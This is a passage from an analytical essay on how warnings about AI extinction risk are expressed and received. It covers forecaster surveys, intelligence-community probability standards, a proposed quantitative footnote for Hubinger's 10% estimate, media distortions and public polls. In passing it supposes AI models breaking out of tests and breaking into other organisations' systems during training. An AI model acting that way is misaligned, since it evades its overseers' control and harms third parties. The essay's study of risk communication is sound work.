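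| Group | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group started with an estimate 250 times as high as the sceptics' and finished with one about 170 times as high. The researchers found little sign that people had misunderstood each other or hadn't tried. The two sides expected much the same things to happen by 2030, so even the most informative events they could think of before then would have closed only a small part of the gap. They disagreed about what would happen later, because the sceptics expected slower change and wanted stronger evidence for a claim they considered extraordinary. When the question covered a wider range of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were much closer, at 40% and 30%. People arguing about "AI doom" without numbers and dates might never have discovered where they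 agreed and disagreed.

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2022, the experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated progress on other AI tests, the superforecasters by more. Across all subjects, though, the two groups' short-term forecasts were about equally accurate, and people with better short-term records were neither more nor less worried about extinction. The superforecasters' mistakes are a reason to distrust their sense of how fast AI is improving, but they are weaker evidence about whether people could control what it becomes, which the higher estimates of extinction risk also depend on.

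Professional forecasters can also mislabel a figure as a probability. The institute's newer panel asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and changed the wording after titotal and others objected. The two figures can differ, because if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose that scenario, the probability of a majority choosing it would be zero.

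The panel's 2026 forecasts, discussed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, show how one event can push experts in opposite directions. Some forecasters expected governments to restrict new models soon because Anthropic had chosen not to release its Mythos model widely, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought the same decision made government action less urgent, since companies were already restraining themselves. The two groups needed to agree on how governments behave before Anthropic's decision could bring their views closer together.

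### Words and numbers in national security

Officials have long had trouble with verbal probabilities. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, meant odds of about 65:35 in favour, and was surprised to learn that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

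Numbers can frustrate officials as well. In 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him different probabilities that Osama bin Laden was living in a particular house in Pakistan, some below 50% and one as high as 95%. He later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and said he had treated the odds as 50-50. Still, he could see from the numbers that his advisers disagreed, which he might have missed if they had all said "probably."

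Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser tested how numbers affect national security professionals in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017). In one experiment, participants considered proposals for risky action that described the uncertainties in either words or numbers. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support the action and more eager to gather further information first. Many people in the field had feared that an exact figure would have the opposite effect by making a guess look reliable enough to act on.

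In another experiment, the professionals estimated probabilities themselves. Those who used numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, and the effect was strongest among those with the worst judgement. A percentage may therefore help the official who reads it even if producing it made the researcher overconfident.

It's less clear how the extra caution would affect decisions about AI. In the experiment, the cautious choice was to hold off on a risky action. Officials deciding whether to halt the training of more capable models could see continued training as the risky action, or they could see the halt as risky because it might delay medicines or help a rival country. So a number might make one official slower to ban a model and another slower to allow it.

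Friedman, Zeckhauser and three other researchers examined 888,328 forecasts of world events. When they rounded the forecasters' percentages to the few levels that common phrases can express, the forecasts became less accurate, so the exact numbers contained information that would have been lost in words. But the outcomes were mostly known within months, and forecasters could learn from them. Nobody has shown that the difference between 8% and 12% is meaningful in a forecast of extinction.

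### Officials' views on AI

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. In 2022, slightly more officials expected AI's long-term effects to be good than bad, but a year later 55% expected bad effects and 22% expected good ones.

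ChatGPT came out and public warnings about AI multiplied between the two surveys, so we can't tell from the change whether officials responded to the technology, the warnings or something else. About 52% said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. These officials might rely on the tone of a warning, or on the reputation of whoever gives it, as much as other busy people do, but Hatz and colleagues didn't test that.

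A 2026 survey came closer to asking whether officials' policies fit their beliefs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers people with experience in American national security, nearly half of whom had worked for the Defense Department. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above their own limit for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. These answers are more useful for officials to debate than a bare p(doom), because each person compared an estimate with the level of risk they would accept. The institute finished the survey before the summer's break-ins, which its lead author was sure would have affected the results.

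### Feeling in expert judgement

Experts' feelings can influence their estimates even when they have numbers in front of them. Slovic and his colleagues asked 97 British toxicologists to rate 30 chemical items, such as benzene and aspirin, from bad to good on first impression. The toxicologists then judged the risk of exposure to each at less than a hundredth of the level that would concern a regulator. All but two tended to see more risk in the chemicals they felt worse about, even though they might have been expected to call nearly all the risks very low at that dose. The typical correlation between bad feeling and judged risk was about 0.5.

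Some of that may be sensible, since toxicologists presumably have negative feelings about benzene because they know what larger doses do, but the question was about the small dose. AI researchers' feelings about the models they build or test could distort their estimates in the same way.

The way a number is presented affects doctors' decisions. In a 1982 study by Barbara McNeil and three colleagues, 84% of physicians preferred surgery to radiation for lung cancer when they read survival rates, but only 50% did when they read the equivalent death rates. The form of a number also affected the psychiatrists and psychologists who kept more patients in hospital after reading "20 out of every 100." Valerie Reyna and three colleagues found in 2014 that describing a choice as gains or losses affected intelligence agents more than college students, and that the agents were more confident in their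 decisions.

None of these studies tested how an AI researcher's expressed fear or grief affects other AI researchers, and nobody else seems to have tested it directly. Field's emotional reading comes closest, but it described a future scenario rather than a researcher's own fear. The ten self-described experts at Harvard heard an hour of argument. A direct test would be hard to run because AI researchers often know each other and would already have an opinion of the speaker.

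In late 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry" because he now expected AI to start improving itself very rapidly in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some people who had been more sceptical partly changed their minds around then. It also describes a report by METR, a group that tests AI systems, which found that AI development at Anthropic was already going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. The sceptics could have been reacting to the report, to their colleagues' distress or to both, so these events don't show how much emotion alone influences experts. Anthropic had removed the most important data before the report was published, so other researchers couldn't check how well it justified the fear. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR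 and is very worried herself, asked for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

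## Whether requiring a quantitative footnote would change the debate

One way to get some of the detail Cotra wanted would be to require a quantitative footnote on any strong public claim about AI risk. The footnote would briefly give the event, the period, the conditions, the probability or range, and the basis for that estimate. Nobody seems to have proposed exactly this rule, although several people have come close.

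The closest proposal to a required quantitative footnote is a 2024 forum post, *AIS terminology proposal*. It proposes that AI safety researchers use the IPCC's defined phrases whenever they put a likelihood into words, especially in public. The author saw a problem at the extremes, because the IPCC's "virtually certain" covers everything from 99% up and so can't distinguish 99% from 99.99%. One reader suggested putting the number in brackets after the phrase so that nobody would have to look up a definition. Neither asked writers to explain where the number came from.

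In PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, the physicist Max Tegmark says companies building superintelligence "have to calculate the percentage" chance of losing control of it. His model is the work physicists did during the Second World War on whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. As Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others worked out whether the reactions could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that they could not. Those physicists could base their calculation on physics, whereas a company that followed Tegmark's advice today would mostly be publishing its employees' subjective probabilities.

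Gold wants the opposite rule. He thinks AI researchers should warn people and explain how things could go wrong, but leave out the probability.

### A footnote for Hubinger's claim

Here is the note that Hubinger could have attached to his post, filled in only with what he said.

| Part of the note | Entry | Did Hubinger state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills all humans | Yes |
| Period | September 2026 to September 2036 | Yes, as "within the next decade" |
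| Date of the estimate | September 8, 2026 | Yes, through the date of the post |
| Probability | More than 10%, or more than about 1.05% a year at a constant rate | He gave the 10% but no yearly rate |
| Upper end of the range | – | Never stated |
| Cause | Superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement | Yes, in a follow-up |
| Conditions | – | Never stated |
| Basis | Personal judgement | He called it personal but never explained how he reached it |
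| What would change it | – | Never stated |

The yearly figure of 1.05% is the constant risk that would leave a 90% chance of getting through all ten years, since 0.9895^10 is about 0.9. But Hubinger is worried about later models, so he probably expects the risk to rise. If the risk were zero for the first five years and constant for the next five, it would be about 2.1% a year in the second half. He didn't say how the risk would change over time, so the footnote should call the 1.05% a conversion and not his estimate.

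When an estimate doesn't state its conditions, readers tend to supply their own. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, opened by saying the danger applied "without proper safeguards". Hubinger's post has no such condition. Hubinger may have meant 10% if nobody adds safeguards, or 10% after allowing for the chance that somebody does, and the second would be much more alarming.

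The last row would probably help other people most, because it would show them what to look for. An invented example of an entry is, "I would halve my estimate if researchers could reliably find a hidden goal that someone had deliberately trained into a model." Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. A good plan would presumably lower his figure, but nobody can tell whether it would fall to 9% or to 1%.

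### What the rule would do to writers

In a 1999 review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that having to justify a claim makes people think harder about it only under fairly narrow conditions. In a Government Executive (2017) interview, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps when people learn, before they have made up their minds, that they will have to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know. People tend to move toward the audience's view if they know it, and to look for reasons why they were right if they have already committed themselves in public.

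Hubinger had publicly agreed with a former colleague and could guess what many of his followers thought, so if someone had demanded a footnote the next day, he might well have produced the best defence he could of 10% instead of asking whether it should have been 3%. Requiring a footnote would do more good if writers filled it in before drafting the warning and showed it to a reviewer they hadn't chosen.

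Accountability may work even less well in the workplace than in the laboratory. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, in which staff from several advertising agencies took part. Making them accountable did not always lead them to stress the most accurate information, and sometimes led them to stress whatever the people they answered to would accept. An Anthropic researcher answers both to worried colleagues and to an employer that is about to sell shares, and the two may want different numbers.

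Some institutions already regulate how their writers express probability. The IPCC has done so since the 1990s, and under a 2010 guidance note its writers must also rate how much evidence they have and how well it agrees. Large teams of scientists have therefore kept to a shared vocabulary for decades on a contentious subject. But Budescu found that readers often take the phrases to mean something other than what the IPCC intends.

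American intelligence agencies have stricter rules for expressing uncertainty. Their October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used words of confidence without explaining them, and nobody found the weapons. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate and the September 11 attacks led Congress to require in 2004 that someone check whether analysts express uncertainty properly. Intelligence Community Directive 203 put this requirement into practice in 2007.

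The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, issued the current version of its *Analytic Standards* in 2015. Analysts who express a likelihood have to choose from seven ranges, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). They have to explain the basis for their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, and say whether a judgement has changed since the last report. Where appropriate, they should name signs that would change their minds. These rules cover nearly everything in the proposed footnote. "More than 10%" would not meet the standard, because it overlaps six of the seven ranges.

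Standard phrases can also be a problem. Under the directive, a 10% chance is "very unlikely", and on the British government's probability yardstick, anything from 10% to 20% is "highly unlikely". An official who followed either scale would have to write that an AI with a 10% chance of killing everyone is very or highly unlikely to do so, and many readers would stop worrying at that point. The phrases describe only how likely an event is, so for extinction it is safer to give the number. Senator Sanders would also have had trouble with the yardstick. He called AI's escape from human control "a very real possibility", but British analysts reserve "realistic possibility" for a chance of 40% to just under 50%.

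It's hard to tell how well people follow these rules. A commenter on another copy of *AIS terminology proposal* wrote that British national security publications use the yardstick very consistently, and that it has spread to other departments as civil servants change jobs. In The Cipher Brief, a former American analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments recalled that only "a tiny percentage" used the framework of Directive 203. He found it cumbersome, and thought some of the best intelligence work is a quick email or phone call. Both accounts are personal impressions rather than systematic counts.

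In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages into two of its main product lines as an experiment, according to a historical article from the CIA. Almost forty years later, the directive still used words with numerical ranges attached rather than percentages alone.

Even so, the agencies can enforce their rules more easily than anyone could enforce a rule for AI warnings, because they employ the writers, review their work and can withhold a report that breaks the rules. A researcher posting on X has no editor. Choosing a number might also make her more confident, as it did the national security professionals in the experiments by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser.

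### How many readers would see it

Most readers would never look at the footnote. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) recorded how people used references on the English Wikipedia for four weeks, excluding editors and bots. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views (0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile). Over the four weeks, 93% of the cited links received no clicks.

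A footnote that explains a claim resembles the small box that appears when a reader points at a footnote number. Desktop readers opened one of these boxes for more than a second in 1.4% of page views. If Hubinger's post had included a footnote, its 40.2 million views would have led to about 560,000 openings at that rate, or about 117,000 at the overall rate for clicks.

These click rates may be too low for a post. People click more on short Wikipedia pages (0.68%) than on long ones (0.27%), and more on poor articles than on good ones, presumably because they haven't found what they came for. Hubinger's post is about fifty words long and leaves out a lot. But many people read X on a phone, where Wikipedia's readers clicked least, and a view on X can be a one-second glance while scrolling.

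A footnote can matter even if only a small share of a big audience opens it. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) reports that Wikipedia's references got more than 14 million clicks in a month. On desktop computers, 34% of clicks on a footnote number led straight to a click on a source, so readers who start checking often continue. These readers are also unlikely to be a random sample of the audience. A journalist or legislative aide who opens the note can pass on what she finds to thousands of people who didn't.

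For everyone else, the important parts have to be in the sentence. Wintle and colleagues' results support this, since a range beside the phrase helped far more than one behind a link. Hubinger could have written, "My own guess, which I can't derive from any model, is that there is a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone by September 2036." That takes about thirty words and leaves only the conditions, the upper limit, the reasoning and what would change his mind for the note.

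### What happens to a number in the press

A footnote can also help only if journalists report its contents. The Los Angeles Times correctly gave Hubinger's period as "the next decade" in the body of its article, but the summary at the top shortened it to "this decade" and credited the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" in general.

Other journalists made different changes. Maxwell's headline dropped the "more than" from "more than 10%", although her article quoted the post in full. Read literally, the opening of Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'* applies the percentage to the wrong claim, giving a more than 10% chance that researchers "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* presents Coxon's 10% within ten years as the best-known figure of September. This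 may not be a mix-up with Hubinger, because Coxon gave TMZ the same figure, but the article omits his condition that the companies don't get things in check.

The most misleading case is a Business Times headline, *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*. It seems to come from Hinton's older estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI would end humanity within 30 years, but it gives only the upper figure and omits the 30 years. At a constant rate, a 20% chance over 30 years is about 0.74% a year. That is lower than the 1.05% a year for Hubinger's 10% estimate, although "one in five" sounds twice as bad.

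A footnote wouldn't have prevented most of these errors. The Los Angeles Times and Maxwell each printed the correct wording in the same article as the error. The errors came from shortening the text for a summary or headline, when a footnote is the first thing cut. A better defence is to choose words that are hard to shorten wrongly. For example, "by September 2036" can't be accidentally shortened to "this decade" the way "within the next decade" easily can.

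The note might improve interviews more than headlines. When Hinton backed Hubinger's estimate on the BBC's Newsnight, the presenter, as Ball describes it, could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball complains that hardly anyone asked where the claims came from. An interviewer with the table above could ask about its three blank entries and the unexplained basis. According to Harford, Hinton added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

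### False precision

The most serious objection is that the rule would produce more numbers that nobody should trust. A researcher with only a vague worry, who can now say "serious risk", would have to invent a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation*, already object that a percentage makes guesswork look rigorous. A footnote might make this problem worse, because it looks scholarly even to people who don't read it.

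The footnote would have to include the words "personal judgement, not the output of a model", an explanation that a bare percentage lacks. This helps only readers who see the note, which is another reason to put the words in the sentence with the number.

A speaker can also give two figures instead of one. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this in a brief with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three of the sides, one with a star and two blank, and are asked for the probability of rolling a star. You know of only one star, so the evidence supports at least one in six. The three hidden sides might all have stars, so you can't rule out four in six. The gap between the two figures shows how much you don't know. A single estimate of one in three, the proportion among the sides you have seen, would hide that gap. A researcher could likewise report that her evidence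 supports a risk of at least 1% and that she can't exclude 40%.

Such a range may not help anyone decide. If a ban is worthwhile when the risk is above 5%, a legislator given a range of 1% to 40% still can't tell whether to support one. But she would at least know that the question was open, whereas a single figure of 10% might persuade her that it was settled.

### Worries that nobody can quantify

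Some of the best warnings come from people who have no number. The night before the Challenger launch, managers asked the engineer Roger Boisjoly to quantify his concern about the cold. He later testified that he couldn't, because he lacked the data, and could say only that a cold launch was "away from goodness". A rule requiring him to give a probability would have suppressed his warning. Even without such a rule, the demand for numbers helped the managers overrule him.

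An employee who has watched a model break out of a test may be in a similar position. She knows what she saw, but not how to turn that into a probability of extinction. The rule should therefore let her write "I can't give a probability" in that row, as long as she fills in the others. Boisjoly could easily have filled those in, because he knew the event he feared, the conditions, the evidence, and that warmer weather would have reassured him.

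Governments can act on a note like that, as they have on three risks that Lawfare lists: climate change, pandemics and genetic modification.

But permission to leave the number out could become an excuse for vagueness. Sherman Kent faced this problem in 1951, when estimating the likelihood of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. He recalled in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that the answer may have been unknowable, because Moscow might not have decided yet. He still thought analysts had a duty to judge how likely an attack was and to find wording that conveyed exactly that judgement. A fair compromise might let someone reporting what she saw in a test leave the number out, but require one from someone who calls for a ban because extinction is likely, since her argument depends on how likely it is.

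### Reassurance without a footnote

In practice, people might demand footnotes only for warnings. According to Homeland Security News Wire's article, extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and technical experts have a particular responsibility when they talk about catastrophe. The article is right that an outcome's severity shows little about its probability. But confident reassurance is also a claim about the future, and people rarely ask for its basis.

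The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) says that "AI is not poised to extinguish humankind", but gives no probability or time frame. It relies on Michael Vermeer, a security researcher at RAND, who calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" because each involves untestable assumptions about how events will unfold. Yet Vermeer and his colleagues have also written that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out". A quantitative footnote would have had to reconcile the column's claim with that statement, perhaps by saying that the columnist thought the risk was below one in a thousand before 2050 and explaining why.

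The remedy is to define a strong claim so that it covers reassurances as well as warnings. "AI will not kill us" needs an event, a period and a basis as much as "AI could kill us" does. Even then, the burden would not be equal, because a company can reassure the public by releasing a cheerful product and saying nothing about risk, and a rule about claims would not apply.

### Who would enforce it

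An American law that made people attach probabilities to their opinions would probably violate the First Amendment, and few people would want officials to grade warnings about an industry they regulate or promote. Employers could impose the rule on their staff, but they could then silence an employee by rejecting the footnote.

Grading is difficult even for willing institutions. Under Directive 203, every agency runs a review programme, ODNI reports its findings to Congress, and an independent ombuds hears analysts' complaints. Even so, van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, asked whether the reviewers' scale is reliable (two reviewers would give a report the same score) and valid (a high score means good analysis).

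Tegmark hopes several companies will agree on one method and thereby put political pressure on the rest. AI companies' record with voluntary limits isn't encouraging. According to The Business Times, nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds at which their models would require caution, then moved them as competition grew.

That leaves newspapers and broadcasters, which can add the rule to their house style without anyone's permission. An editor could require that every probability appear with the period it covers and whose estimate it is, and that reporters ask what it is based on. The rule would apply to optimists too, and an editor following it would have caught the mistake in the Los Angeles Times summary. It wouldn't cover posts on X, where Coxon and Hubinger reached most of their readers.

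### Adding forecasts that people can score

A footnote about extinction can make a speaker accountable for her reasoning but never for the accuracy of her forecast. This may matter because accountability for both seems to have advantages over accountability for either alone. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* compared forecasters who were accountable for their reasoning, their accuracy, or both. Those accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for their reasoning, and shared their knowledge better than those accountable only for accuracy.

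A speaker could get some of this benefit by adding a few forecasts with short deadlines. As an invented example, Hubinger might have given a 70% chance that an AI company would disclose within a year that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems during training. His Brier score would be 0.09 if a company disclosed this and 0.49 if none did. After several dozen such forecasts, people could check whether the events he gave a 70% chance had happened about 70% of the time.

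A forecaster would have to list all his forecasts in advance. Harford tells of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who thought Newton's physics could predict the economy. The method didn't work especially well, but Babson built a reputation anyway by heavily advertising the forecasts that had come true.

The AI forecasters in Tetlock's new project already publish most of what a footnote needs. By Harford's account, they put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Extinction would kill far more than a billion, so their figure for extinction by 2030 must also be below 0.5%. That is less than a twentieth of the figure the Los Angeles Times summary attributed to Anthropic's researchers for about the same period. Readers can see the size of the disagreement because both claims include an event, a date and a number.

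Good scores on short-term forecasts probably wouldn't settle the disagreement about AI risk, because the worried and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's second project expected much the same events by 2030.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have tested the rule on readers. The simplest test would be to randomly assign people to read one of four versions of the same warning.

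| | No footnote | Footnote |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain text** | The warning in neutral words | The same, with the note shown below it |
| **Emotional text** | The same facts from a speaker who says she is frightened | The same, with the note shown below it |

People in the left-hand column would see a footnote about something irrelevant, such as the speaker's career, so that the texts are equally long. This would also show whether a footnote impresses people regardless of what it says.

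Besides rating their concern, participants should answer factual questions about which event the speaker predicted, by when, and whether the figure was hers or her employer's. They would give their own probability for the event and their views on a policy. They would also retell the warning in one sentence, as if to a friend, so that coders could count how many changed the time frame or dropped a condition. To test reasoning, researchers could vary the basis given in the footnote, from years of relevant tests to a hunch, and see whether participants' estimates changed accordingly. A second questionnaire a week later would show what participants remembered.

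The most interesting question is whether the footnote has a larger effect when the text is emotional. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and they calculate it by subtracting the footnote's effect on readers of the plain text from its effect on readers of the emotional text. Suppose researchers want to detect an interaction of 0.1 standard deviations on, say, readers' own estimates. If each of the four groups has n people, and σ is the standard deviation of their answers, each group's average has a standard error of σ/√n. The interaction combines four independent averages, so its standard error is twice as large, 2σ/√n.

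For a two-sided test at the 5% level to succeed 80% of the time, the true interaction has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. So

0.1σ = 2.80 × 2σ/√n

√n = 5.60 / 0.1 = 56

n = 56² = 3,136

That is about 3,100 people in each cell and about 12,500 in total. Detecting a footnote effect of the same size, averaged over both texts, would take only a quarter as many people, because each half of the sample would then form one group. With about 300 people per cell, the size of Roniger's groups, the experiment could reliably detect only an interaction of at least about 0.32 standard deviations, which is larger than the average effect of frightening messages in Tannenbaum and colleagues' review.

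The note has to be visible to everyone assigned to a version that includes it. If participants had to open it, and 1.4% did, as on Wikipedia, few would read it. If reading it shifted answers by half a standard deviation among people who saw the emotional version and had no effect on the others, the average interaction would be 0.007 standard deviations. The experiment would then need about 640,000 people in each cell. Researchers should therefore use one study to measure how the note affects people who read it, and another, on a real website, to measure how many people read it.

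## What followed the public warnings of 2023 and 2026

Nobody has run such an experiment, so the only evidence of how whole countries react to warnings about AI comes from opinion polls and political events. This evidence is weak because other events in the same month as a famous warning could also have caused any change.

### After the letters of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". No leading company announced a pause. In May, the Center for AI Safety released its statement, a single calm sentence that compared extinction by AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither text gave a probability.

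Americans became more worried about AI in 2023, and their concern then levelled off. Pew Research Center regularly asks them whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, according to OODA Loop's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). Two years later it was 50%, according to Pew Research Center's *Views of AI’s impact on society and human abilities* (2025).

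Both letters appeared between the two surveys that show the jump. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released just before the first survey, also became a household name in those months. Concern didn't rise simply because more people had heard of AI. It rose by 16 points to 47% among people who had heard a lot about AI, and by 19 points to 58% among those who had heard a little. The people who had heard a lot were less concerned, so an increase in their numbers would by itself have lowered overall concern. We can't tell from Pew's question whether the letters, the chatbot or something else changed people's minds.

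Much of this concern had little to do with extinction. In 2025, 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), 27% of them said their main reason was that AI would erode human abilities and relationships, while 17% mentioned people's ability to control it. Only about one American in ten therefore rated the risks as high mainly because of control.

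The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked about the statement more directly. In its 2023 poll of 1,001 Americans, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction by AI should be a global priority (Portfolio, *Kiderült, mennyire rettegnek az emberek a mesterséges inelligenciától*, 2023), and 72% wanted to slow AI down, while 8% wanted to speed it up (Vox, *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*). Without an earlier poll on the same questions, these figures can't show that the letters persuaded anyone.

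Trippenbach and colleagues checked Google searches for signs of lasting interest. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the letter, the statement and the international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. In a June 2025 survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, so its salience (how important people think an issue is relative to others) was low.

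The survey is better evidence than the searches. Google Trends shows searches relative to the highest point on the chart, so a term can look close to zero because another week or another term had far more searches. Someone alarmed by the statement might also have searched for something else, such as "is AI dangerous" or the name of a scientist who signed it. Trippenbach and colleagues call the search data illustrative and acknowledge that searches jump with the news. The jump they observed in August 2025 may have faded just as quickly.

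Governments responded in 2023 even though the public wasn't searching for the topic. Britain announced the Bletchley summit about a week after the statement, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration there that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Officials had probably started planning the summit earlier, so the statement was probably not the only cause. Still, a warning can influence officials without first making AI a popular issue. Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public cares little about a subject, elites and institutions mostly decide policy. They treat this as a reason to mobilise the public, but it is also a reason to talk to officials.

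### Polls from September and October 2026

Several organisations polled Americans in the five weeks after Coxon's posts. Public First questioned 2,064 adults for Politico (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026), and YouGov questioned 2,051 for CBS News (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Reuters/Ipsos polled 1,277 people (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The other results in the table come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The table paraphrases the poll questions.

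| Poll | Dates | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | How great is the risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | Is AI good enough to pause, or should development continue for its benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS/YouGov | September 16–18 | Are you worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most are |
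| CBS/YouGov | September 16–18 | What should happen to AI development? | Most want to slow it, not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20 | Is AI having a positive or negative effect on society? | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 17–20 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac | Published September 30 | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
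| Quinnipiac | Published September 30 | What should US companies do about the pace of development? | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | October 9–13 | How great is the risk that AI's growth leads to human extinction? | 33% high |

The share of Americans worried about extinction is 33%, 63% or 73%, depending on the poll. These results don't contradict one another. Someone who thinks AI has a 3% chance of killing everyone could tell Quinnipiac that they are somewhat concerned, tell Public First that the risk is moderate, and tell Ipsos that it isn't high.

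Public First offered only verbal probabilities, so the answers also can't show whether people had absorbed Hubinger's number. Someone who accepted his 10% had to decide whether to call the risk "moderate" or "significant". The 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain were far more pessimistic than Coxon or Hinton, so they had not simply adopted the best-known estimate. Some may have held that view for years, and others may have picked the strongest option to show alarm.

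Wording makes just as much difference to support for a pause. The Data for Progress poll published the day after Coxon resigned found 68% in favour, and Public First's poll for Politico found 48% a week later. Differences between the polls explain the drop better than the week of warnings does. Data for Progress described a particular bill to likely voters, while Public First asked all adults and gave them an attractive alternative, that advanced AI could bring significant benefits. When Quinnipiac added the option of slowing down, only 30% chose to stop.

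About half the people in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Quinnipiac found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people therefore seem to think these leaders are sincere but don't trust them.

Public First asked the same questions in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that, across the six countries, between 45% and 51% of people wanted a pause and between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk, so American politics isn't needed to explain why so many people say they are worried. But these figures measure levels of opinion rather than changes in it, so they don't show that the September warnings caused the worry.

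### Questions asked before and after September 8

Reuters/Ipsos asked the same question about AI's effect on society in August and September. The share who saw a negative effect rose from 36% to 39%, the highest since the series began in March. The September poll had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points.

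The true change could therefore range from a fall of about one point to a rise of about seven. Opinion would have to move by about six points for two polls this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

In September, Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which it called "little changed" from March. The Hugging Face break-in and the warnings both came between the two polls. Unless something else pushed opinion the other way, neither had much effect on how people expect AI to affect their own lives. Their views about extinction may still have changed, because a person can expect a chatbot to help her at work next year and also fear what its successors will do.

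The headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll from September 18–21, gives a different impression. In the poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. YouGov also reported growing worry in Britain in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in the week of the warnings.

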